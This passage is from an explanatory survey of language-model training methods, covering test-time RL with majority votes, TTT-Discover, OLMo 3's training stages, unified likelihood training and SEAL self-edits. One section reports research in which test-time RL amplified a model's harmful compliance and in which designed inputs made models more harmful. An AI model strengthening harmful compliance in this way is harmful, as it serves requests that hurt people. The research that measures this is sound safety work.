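| MATH-500 | 54.6 | +36.7 | 3.8 | +15.1 |
| AMC | 42.2 | +32.5 | 0.0 | +9.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | +27.3 | 0.0 | +5.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, which is hard to explain without memorisation. A more serious problem for TTRL is that the model's MATH-500 score rose even when Wu and colleagues rewarded majority answers they knew to be wrong, or gave random rewards. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that the reward taught the model any mathematics. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

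However, memorisation is unlikely to explain all of TTRL's results. Llama could complete hardly any of the questions and still improved on all three benchmarks, although the completion figures are for the base version and Zuo and colleagues used the instruction-tuned one. The Llama gains are probably the better guide to what TTRL does on new questions. They are less than half the size of Qwen's, and some of that difference may reflect Qwen's greater skill at mathematics.

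TTRL can also make a model worse. In *TTRSD*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 20 unlabelled examples to adapt a Qwen vision-language model, then tested it on other questions. TTRL raised the model's accuracy on some benchmarks but cut it from 71.3% to 58.3% on one set of visual mathematics problems, and its average accuracy was slightly below the unadapted model's. If a model misreads a diagram the same way every time, sampling more answers only adds votes for the wrong answer.

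### TTRL can strengthen harmful or safe behaviour

Deployed models also receive requests that aren't mathematics problems, and on these a majority vote can reward a refusal or a harmful reply. In March 2026, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues reported in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates. They mixed harmful requests into a set of AMC questions and ran TTRL on five small models. Models that mostly refused the harmful requests usually refused more of them afterwards. In one case where a model mostly complied, its rate of harmful compliance rose from 82% to 94%.

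The behaviour that "dominates" can be the less frequent one. Another model complied with 74% of one set of requests before training and with none afterwards. TTRL compares final answers, and refusals tend to end in the same few words while harmful replies all differ, so refusals can win the vote even when they are in the minority. Harmful compliance fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and request set.

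This effect is an unintended result of how the program counts votes, and it doesn't always favour safety. Adding ordinary, harmless instructions to the mathematics questions made three models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and deliberately designed inputs could also make a model more harmful. Simple filters did not solve the problem.

Mixing in harmful requests also lowered reasoning accuracy. TTRL on AMC questions alone raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy from 22.0% to 31.5%. With the mixture, the model ended between 18.1% and 21.7%, below where it started, even though the researchers trained it for longer to give it the same amount of AMC practice. Some models began to reuse stock phrases, or even the same answer, for unrelated problems.

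### TTT-Discover: one excellent solution

For some problems, a program can score a solution even though nobody knows the best one. For instance, it can time a piece of code or check what bound a mathematical construction proves. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, a method that uses such scores to train a model on a single open problem.

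Its aim differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to do well on average because people will use it repeatedly. Here the researchers need one record-breaking solution and can then throw the model away. They therefore replace the average reward with what they call an entropic objective:

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where R is a solution's score, and β here sets how strongly the objective favours high scores. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 3 nine times out of ten and 10 the rest of the time. The steady policy has the better average, 5 against 3.7. With β = 1, the entropic objective is still 5 for the steady policy but about 7.7 for the erratic one. Nearly all of that comes from the single score of 10, so training would concentrate on repeating whatever produced it. A large β can make early training unstable, and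 a small one gives too little weight to the tiny improvements that matter later, so the program adjusts β as it goes.

TTT-Discover also builds on earlier attempts instead of always starting again. It stores past solutions and chooses which to develop next by giving each solution s the priority

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Q(s) is the best score reached by any attempt starting from s, or the score of s itself if there have been no attempts. P(s) is higher for solutions that rank well. n(s) is the number of times the program has developed s or its descendants, and T is the total number of developments. The last term therefore favours promising solutions that the program has rarely developed, and the constant c sets how strongly it does so. Q uses the best score instead of the average because, again, the goal is a single success.

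The researchers trained a LoRA on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps with 512 attempts each. A run cost about $500. The table compares the results with the best as of January 2026, and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without this training.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
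| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an A100 processor, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul on an H100 processor, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

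The Erdős problem is about how evenly one can spread the differences between two equal halves of a list of whole numbers. The gain is small, but 16 times as large as the previous AI improvement. TriMul is a calculation used in predicting protein structures. TTT-Discover also scored 0.71 on removing noise from single-cell gene data, compared with 0.64 for the standard method and 0.70 for OpenEvolve, a search program that used the same model without training it. Besides the miss on the second inequality, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that TTT-Discover did not beat the best human code for another processor task and only matched the record for packing circles into a square.

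Separate runs on TriMul show how much each part contributed. The figures are the best H100 runtimes in microseconds.

| | Starting afresh each time | Reusing earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No weight updates | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updates for average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Updates for the entropic objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reuse, which is also possible with a frozen model, made the largest difference. Weight updates had almost no effect without it. With reuse, they helped substantially only under the entropic objective, which moved the result from well behind the best human code to ahead of it. The comparison covers one problem with one run per setting, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

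### AlphaProof and problems without partial credit

TTT-Discover needs a score that can improve gradually, but a proof is either valid or not, so a model whose attempts all fail learns nothing. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, avoids this by training on easier variants of the target problem. As Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it, the system prompts a language model to generate the variants, then uses reinforcement learning on them. A proof checker supplies the reward. The model can solve some of the variants, so it can learn from them and work up to the original problem. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

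### When to trust a test-time reward

A majority vote is reliable on a question only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can go wrong. A small sample can produce the wrong winner by chance, and more samples fix that. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time with nine samples and about 5% with 65.

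A model's answers can agree strongly and still be wrong. Detecting a wrong majority generally requires information from outside the model. A developer could check the votes on a small labelled sample of similar questions before training, then stop training early. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a tool in the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

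A program that checks solutions independently gives a much better reward, because it doesn't become less accurate as the model grows more confident. For the Erdős problem, anyone can evaluate the new construction and confirm the bound. A proof checker is similarly reliable if the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Other scores measure only part of what people want. The organisers of the TriMul competition confirmed that the winning code met their rules, but warned that its low-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the gene-data result, cautioned that a better score may not lead to better biological insights. The program scored both solutions correctly, but experts still had to judge whether they were useful.

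## Separate stages or one mixture: OLMo 3 and unified training

Most developers post-train a model in stages, usually with SFT first and reinforcement learning last, and publish only the result. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, also published the data and checkpoints from every stage of OLMo 3, its 2025 family of language models, so anyone can see what each stage added. A year later, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argued that the stages can share one learning rule, and that mixing their data can work better than switching abruptly from one kind to the next. (This is a different Song from the one behind *Beyond Perplexity*.)

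### What each stage of OLMo 3 added

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe six stages for the 32-billion-weight Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Data | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text | Predict the next token |
| Midtraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics, code, questions and worked reasoning | Predict the next token |
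| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents | Predict the next token |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples of reasoning and answers | Predict the example answer |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs of answers | Prefer the better answer |
| RLVR | 105,000 prompts | Raise the average reward |

The first three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. The last three took about nine days, including several runs of each to find good settings.

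Midtraining is a short extra phase on carefully chosen text. The team did two runs, each using less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, and averaged the weights of the resulting models. The average mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 and the programming score from 29.8 to 39.7. The score on multiple-choice science questions rose less, from 72.3 to 75.6.

Some of the midtraining data, such as instructions and worked reasoning, would normally belong to SFT. A midtraining run with this material did better on every group of tests than a run without it. Long-context extension then lowered the mathematics score to 61.4, even though two thirds of its data came from the midtraining mix. In an early experiment, average scores on a set of base-model tests fell by 2.5 points when only one third of the data came from that mix, compared with 0.8 points when two thirds did. So OLMo 3 already mixes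 data across its stages to some extent.

For SFT, the team used reasoning and answers written mostly by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The base model solved 43.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and the SFT model solved 95.6%. The test conditions differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of what SFT added. The next table gives the scores for the later stages. The last column is for OLMo 3.1, which continued the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

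| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat, judged by another model (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

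DPO helped most with chat and programming, while RLVR helped most with following precise instructions, such as keeping to a required format. Running RLVR for longer undid DPO's entire gain in chat.

The DPO data used no human comparisons. For each prompt, the better answer came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. The contrast between them was essential. In a test on a 7-billion-weight development model, further SFT on the better answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the SFT model had already learned from stronger examples, so it gained nothing by imitating these answers.

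The RLVR stage used a modified version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Programs assigned rewards by comparing mathematical answers with a reference, running code against test cases, or checking whether a reply met every stated constraint. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, where another language model scored the reply from 0 to 1, so not all the rewards were strictly verifiable. In a separate experiment, training only on prompts with precise instructions made the model worse at chat, and mixing in the other kinds of prompt prevented this.

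How much a stage adds depends on what came before it. OLMo 3.1 Instruct, a sister model of the same size, answers without writing out long reasoning first. Its AIME 2025 score was 8.2 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 34.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the first version of Think. Think had probably already learned from its SFT examples much of what reinforcement learning would have taught it.

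### Why SFT usually comes first

GRPO learns nothing from a question if every sampled answer is wrong. For a model that solves a question with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, but 81% if SFT has raised p to 10%. A short round of SFT can therefore make reinforcement learning work on a question where its attempts would otherwise almost always be wasted.

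Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a model's ability to reach a useful partial answer and its ability to choose the right next token from there. A model might be able to finish a proof after a good opening step but rarely write that step itself. A demonstration can supply it.

A model can have early successes in reinforcement learning without SFT. Ettinger and colleagues also trained RL-Zero, a 7-billion-weight model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. But midtraining had already included worked reasoning, so the base model had learned from demonstrations too.

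On the 7-billion-weight Think model, reinforcement learning directly after SFT raised the average score from 70.1 to 71.9. With DPO in between, the final score was 74.1. Each result comes from a single run. The DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, which may explain the difference because it gave reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce.

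### When a better SFT score misleads

Starting reinforcement learning from the SFT model with the highest score may not produce the best final model. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights, using SFT and then GRPO, and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

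Repetition caused some of the mismatches. Eight passes over the same examples gave a better SFT score than two, but a worse result after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples also raised the SFT score quickly and left less room for later improvement. In some cases, a model with a better SFT score ended up substantially worse than one that had skipped SFT.

This complicates the finding by Ren and colleagues that eight passes over a small set of reasoning examples beat one pass over a large set. Kang and colleagues agree that some repetition helps. In most of their experiments, two passes over half the data beat one pass over all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning. But a developer who plans to follow SFT with reinforcement learning should probably stop repeating earlier than the SFT score suggests.

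Two models with the same average score can differ in how well they suit the next stage, reinforcement learning. Suppose one model always solves the same 30% of questions and never the rest, while another has a 30% chance on every question. Both score 30% on a single attempt. With 16 attempts per question, the first still solves 30%, but the second solves more than 99%, which gives reinforcement learning a correct answer to reinforce on almost every question.

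Kang and colleagues found that pass@k with a large k and the loss on reasoning examples the model hadn't trained on both predicted the final result better than the SFT score did. That loss rises when a model overfits. These measures explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation in final results. This is useful in companies where separate teams run SFT and reinforcement learning, because the SFT team can improve its own score and still hand over a worse starting point.

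### Reinforcement learning as training on successful answers

Pretraining, midtraining and SFT all raise the probability of given text. Song and colleagues bring reinforcement learning under the same rule by building on MaxRL, a method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Let the reward r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The model's probability of success on prompt x is then

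$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises p, while MaxRL raises its logarithm. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and the gradient of any probability π is π times the gradient of log π. Putting these together gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{p_\theta(x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

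The fraction is the probability that the model gave answer y, given that its answer was correct. SFT raises the same log π, averaged over the example answers. A MaxRL step is therefore an SFT step on the model's own correct answers. Each step changes the model, so the model has to write new answers before the next step.

The choice of answers still matters in practice. In the earlier example about the capital of France, SFT on "Paris" also penalised the correct answer "The capital is Paris". If the model produces these two answers equally often, MaxRL gives them equal shares of the update.

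With every stage in this form, a developer can combine them in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_s \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here s is a source of data, such as web text, demonstrations or the model's correct answers, and λ_s is its share of the mixture. Conventional training uses one source at a time, while unified training can use several at once and changes their shares as training continues.

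Lv and colleagues had made a related argument for post-training alone in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). They write the gradients of SFT and several reinforcement learning methods as versions of one formula that differ in their data and in how strongly each answer counts. Song and colleagues extend the idea to pretraining.

### How much each success counts

The program can't add up every possible answer, so it samples N answers to a question, counts the K correct ones, and estimates p as K/N. Each correct answer then gets a loss weight of N/K, and each incorrect answer gets 0. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 4.

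| Correct answers out of 16 | Loss weight of each | Total in unified training | Total in ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

Every question with at least one success has the same total influence, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning favours questions the model already answers well. A question the model never solves still contributes nothing, so training still needs some early successes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a question has on average 56% of the full influence with 16 samples and 5% with one.

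The logarithm also has a direct connection with pass@k. As *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients for every number of attempts:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, whereas, according to *RL2ML* (2026), MaxRL with N samples keeps the first N terms. MaxRL therefore partly trains the model to solve a question at least once in many attempts. Kang and colleagues found this ability useful for predicting later gains.

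Researchers disagree about whether hard questions should have this extra influence. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies the update by about four when one attempt in 16 succeeds. MaxRL multiplies the update by 16 in the same case. Ettinger and colleagues removed GRPO's division because it favours questions that are too hard or too easy.

### Mixing the stages on logic puzzles

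Song and colleagues first trained models with 124 million weights on puzzles about who lives on which floor of a tower. Pretraining used 20 billion tokens, and midtraining used 510 million tokens of worked solutions, which showed the models how to interpret phrases such as "Ava's best friend" and "the person on the second-highest floor". Reinforcement learning then introduced new combinations, such as the best friend of the person on the highest floor.

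After pretraining, the staged models made one, two or four passes over the worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. The unified models trained on between 133 million and 2.14 billion tokens of worked solutions late in pretraining, and most continued to train on them during reinforcement learning. All the models used MaxRL for reinforcement learning, with 512 sampled answers per update. This stage lasted 6,000 updates on the standard puzzles, or 12,000 when training included larger ones.

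The best unified models were more accurate than the best staged models on both sets of puzzles and on 12-person puzzles, which were larger than any in training. Unified training had the highest accuracy at the smallest and largest total computation budgets, but staged training did better in between.

The results are less clear for coverage, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Song and colleagues report that unified training gives higher coverage overall on the larger puzzles. But in their detailed comparison by computation, staged training has higher coverage except on the unseen 12-person puzzles.

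Unified training more clearly helped models retain what they had learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, the unified models predicted ordinary text and answered general questions about as well as a model that had only been pretrained. Even the staged model that retained the most was noticeably worse at both. However, adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning improved text prediction further but lowered puzzle accuracy in most comparisons.

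One staged model was better than any unified model at the standard puzzles before reinforcement learning, but the best unified models overtook it afterwards, so intermediate scores were again a misleading guide to the final ranking.

The comparison favours unified training in two ways. The researchers tried 25 combinations of mixing during pretraining and reinforcement learning but only six staged versions, so the best unified result had more chances to benefit from luck. Averaging the reinforcement learning results over just two runs reduces this problem only slightly. The staged models also switched completely from one source to the next, whereas OLMo 3 mixes ordinary web text into its midtraining data. Developers who keep separate stages may therefore be able to get part of the advantage by carrying some old data forward.

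Mixing worked solutions with the model's own answers may matter more than using a single loss for both. Song and colleagues also tried calculating a separate loss for each and adding the two with a fixed coefficient, much as InstructGPT did with pretraining text. The unified loss gave the best result on the standard and 12-person puzzles, but separate losses often did better on the larger training puzzles. The main practical advantage of the unified loss is that it needs less tuning.

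### Mathematics first, programming later

A second set of experiments used more realistic data and a model with 760 million weights. The reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, and up to 5% of the tokens came from a 240-million-token mix of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning.

Here single-attempt accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, falling very slightly as the mixing proportion rose, although coverage was highest with the most mixing. Mixing mainly helped retention. It improved prediction of unseen midtraining text, whereas staged training made it worse. It also generally helped with science questions but lowered accuracy in programming.

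The timing of the mixing changed this trade-off. At the same average proportion of 0.5%, stopping the mixing halfway through gave better programming and science scores than constant mixing, but kept less of the improvement in text prediction. Song and colleagues don't identify a single best mixture or schedule.

They then trained all the mathematics models on programming, using 4,000 reinforcement learning updates with no mixing. The unified models started with lower programming accuracy than the staged one but finished with higher accuracy on both benchmarks, and the model with 5% mixing did best. This suggests that how a model learned one task can make it easier or harder to teach the next, though the experiment covers only a few tasks and one small model.

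Song and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty could replace the mixed data. A stronger penalty preserved more of the model's ability to predict text, but the strongest one substantially reduced its mathematics scores. InstructGPT's developers saw a similar result when they raised their KL penalty to protect other abilities.

### What one likelihood rule leaves out

The derivation covers rewards of 0 or 1, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* extends it to any reward between 0 and 1. An RLHF reward model gives scores with no fixed zero or upper limit, so a developer would first have to convert them to this range. The choice of conversion determines how much more a preferred answer counts than other answers. The derivation also takes the reward as given, so it doesn't correct for raters who prefer flattery.

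DPO is harder to fit into the unified loss, which can raise an answer's probability or ignore the answer but has no term that directly lowers the probability of a rejected one. This matters for OLMo 3, where the better answers helped only when DPO contrasted them with worse ones. So the claim that stages differ only in their data holds for SFT and suitable forms of RLVR, but not for every method developers now use.

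Even within the unified framework, the results depend on the reinforcement learning objective. With 2% mixing, the simpler objective that raises p gave higher mathematics accuracy and better retention than MaxRL, but lower coverage.

The framework mostly doesn't cover test-time adaptation. TTT-E2E's next-token loss and TTRL's majority reward would fit the formula, but Tent's entropy loss would not, because it has no example answers to learn from. Many test-time methods also discard their changes after each input, while unified training builds one lasting model. Song and colleagues accept that adapting a finished model to a new task will still need a separate stage.

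Recent systems still train in stages. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), the technical report for a 35-billion-weight model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes training specialist models with SFT and then reinforcement learning, before combining their abilities in one model. The report calls this final step "unified" because it brings together different tasks and ways of working, not because pretraining and post-training share a loss.

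### Is post-training supervised learning at scale?

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, make a broader claim than Song and colleagues. They argue that developers have returned to the late-2010s practice of pretraining a language model and then fine-tuning it for each test. When a difficult new benchmark appears, developers now collect similar examples and build similar practice environments, and scores rise within a year or so. Hassid and colleagues count reinforcement learning as supervised too, because it depends on judgments about which outputs are good.

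To test how much SFT can do alone, they trained models from random weights, with no pretraining. The mathematics models used 3.2 million questions with reasoned answers, and the programming models used 2.6 million. A 7-billion-weight model scored 43% on AIME 2024, and a 14-billion-weight model scored 51% on a version of LiveCodeBench. Pretrained models with the same SFT scored 8 to 20 points higher. A small amount of pretraining, using less than 0.1% of the original computation, closed up to 84% of the gap.

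A model with random weights has no hidden abilities for SFT to unlock, so these results are strong evidence that large-scale SFT can teach skills from scratch. LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis may hold for small amounts of SFT but not for the much larger amounts now used.

Hassid and colleagues tested only SFT, so their results are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning works in the same way. Their tests also closely resemble the training data, although the datasets' creators had removed overlapping questions. A model trained only on mathematics solutions would presumably do badly on questions about history or medicine, where pretraining supplies most of the knowledge.

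Hassid and colleagues also use "supervised" in a different sense from the likelihood rule in unified training. They are concerned with who decides what the model should learn, whereas Song and colleagues are concerned with how each update changes the weights. RLHF is supervised learning in Hassid and colleagues' sense because people's judgments guide it, even where its loss doesn't fit the unified formula. Because developers must anticipate each new task and prepare data for it, Hassid and colleagues recommend training models to learn new tasks for themselves.

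## A model that writes its own fine-tuning data: SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model does part of the developers' usual job of choosing its training examples. The model reads something new, such as a passage of text, and writes training data about it. A program fine-tunes the model on this data and tests it. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kind of data that led to good test results.

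### The inner and outer loops

Zweiger and colleagues use the term "self-edit" for the training data the model writes. For a passage, the self-edit is a list of implications. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, for example, the self-edit might include "Work on the bridge began in about 1924". Training on that sentence should help the model answer a question about when work began, which the passage doesn't state directly.

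The inner loop tries out one self-edit:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a self-edit.
2. The program trains a LoRA on the passage and the self-edit, using the next-token loss.
3. The program removes the passage from the prompt, and the adapted model answers questions about it.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
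2. The program runs the inner loop three times on each self-edit and averages the scores.
3. It keeps the best self-edit for each passage and discards all the LoRAs.
4. It fine-tunes the original model to write the 50 winning self-edits when given their passages.

The inner loop is SFT on examples that the model mostly wrote itself. The outer loop, which runs before the model is used, is reinforcement learning because the model learns from test scores which self-edits to write. During use, the model writes a self-edit for each new passage and the program trains the model on it, which is test-time adaptation.

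The reward is a test score, so this isn't RLHF. It is closer to RLVR, although GPT-4.1 graded the model's answers against the dataset's reference answers, and a language model is a less strict checker than a program. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, from a survey of 1,250 papers, that every self-improvement loop is only as good as its evaluator. SEAL's evaluator is fairly reliable because the questions and reference answers come from outside the model, whereas TTRL uses a majority vote among the model's own answers.

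The outer loop updates the model with ReST-EM, which works like Llama 2's rejection sampling but with self-edits in place of answers. Zweiger and colleagues chose it after finding GRPO and PPO unstable.

The model's weights affect both which self-edits it writes and how much it learns from them, but the update ignores the second effect by treating the reward as fixed. A self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model might not help the current one, so the researchers generate and score new self-edits in every round.

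### Answering questions without the passage

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, and passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. After two rounds of the outer loop, the researchers tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt. For the last column, the model trained on all 200 passages together before answering.

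| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, no reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. This fits the earlier experiment with access codes, where training on a sentence that stated a code lowered the loss but did not make the model recall the code. Adding implications of the passage to the training data helped more, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled their benefit for single passages.

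SEAL leads GPT-4.1 there by about seven questions, too few to show that the smaller model writes better training data. Its 4.4-point lead with 200 passages is more convincing, and also shows that the model's new way of writing self-edits works outside the exact setting where it was learned.

The gains are limited. The model could already answer a third of the questions, and with single passages, SEAL's net improvement equals about a fifth of the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers also chose passages simple enough for the model to understand fully when they are in the prompt. When the passage can be kept in the prompt or looked up again, doing so would almost certainly give better answers.

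### Reinforcement learning or a better prompt?

All these results used a prompt asking for "a list of implications". In an appendix, Zweiger and colleagues tried other prompts on single passages.

| What the prompt asks for | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
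| Several rewritten versions of the passage | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

A model asked for rewritten versions, with no reinforcement learning, did better than the fully trained model with the original prompt. Much of what SEAL learned with the original prompt may therefore have been to write more, which a person could have requested in a few words. But reinforcement learning improved the results with every prompt, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, so it did more than make up for a poor prompt. GPT-4.1 might also have written better data with a different prompt.

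A later experiment makes the benefit of reinforcement learning look less dependable. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran SEAL on Qwen3-8B. Over four rounds, accuracy with the original prompt rose from 20.3% to 27.4%, but accuracy with the rewriting prompt fell from 50.3% to 40.7%. Unlike the SEAL researchers, they left the original passage out of the training data, kept the two best self-edits instead of one, and started from a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. They didn't test these changes separately, so the cause of the decline is unclear.

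Cheong and colleagues also let the model write its own instructions for making training data and choose settings such as the learning rate. When it could consult a record of the best and worst earlier instructions, it reached 45.1%, still below the best result from the human-written rewriting prompt. The model soon stopped exploring, and by the last round the five sets of instructions it proposed were almost identical.

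### Eight selected ARC puzzles

For ARC, the self-edit contains settings, rather than examples, for the kind of test-time training that Akyürek and colleagues had used on these puzzles. The model chooses which transformations to apply to the example grids, whether to calculate the loss on all tokens or only the outputs, and which learning rate and number of passes to use.

Zweiger and colleagues used a 1-billion-weight Llama model, which can't solve most ARC puzzles. They therefore chose 11 puzzles for training and eight for testing, all of which the model could solve with good test-time training settings. The model wrote five self-edits for each of the eight test puzzles, and the researchers counted how many of the 40 led to a correct solution.

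| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 0% |
| Self-edits, no reinforcement learning | 20% |
| SEAL | 72.5% |
| Settings chosen by people | 100% |

The 72.5% is 29 successful self-edits out of 40, and a single puzzle accounts for up to 12.5 points. This figure doesn't measure how many ordinary ARC puzzles SEAL could solve. The experiment shows that a model can learn from very few puzzles to choose workable training settings. But the same human-chosen settings worked for all eight test puzzles, so the model may have learned one good combination of settings without learning to adapt it to each puzzle.

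### Forgetting, cost and the need for questions

SEAL's reward measures only what the model learned from the current passage, so it does not discourage forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on eight passages in sequence, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, added forgetting to the reward. (This is a different Wang from the one behind Tent.) Their system, SCoL, uses implications that a SEAL-trained model wrote in advance. Its own model chooses which layers of the network to update, with the reward

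$$r_t = a_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}(b_s - a_s)$$

Here a_s is the current accuracy on questions about passage s, and b_s is the accuracy just after training on that passage. The second term is the average drop in accuracy on earlier passages, and λ sets its weight. The table shows percentage accuracy over a sequence of 100 passages.

| Method | Just after each passage | Earlier passages, at the end |
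|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |

SCoL forgot far less than SEAL. But always updating the last ten layers retained almost as much, so SCoL's learned choices mainly helped with new passages. By the end of this sequence, even SCoL answered fewer questions about earlier passages correctly than the same model without this training.

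SEAL also needs questions and answers for every passage in the outer loop, which rules out most ordinary text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. Wang and colleagues tried a reward that needs no questions. This reward rises when the model assigns a higher probability to the new text and falls when it assigns a lower probability to earlier text.

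On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, SCoL answered 42.3% of questions correctly after the program had removed the text, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole document in its prompt. For documents up to twice as long, the figures were 37.0% and 35.5%. These tests used only 40 and 20 documents, so the small leads are weak evidence that unlabelled text can supply a useful reward.

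The remaining problem is that SEAL's rewards take a lot of compute. A reward model can score an answer in one run, whereas each SEAL reward requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round involves 750 of these runs and takes about six hours on two H100 processors. SCoL has the same problem because it tries ten choices of layers for each passage during training.

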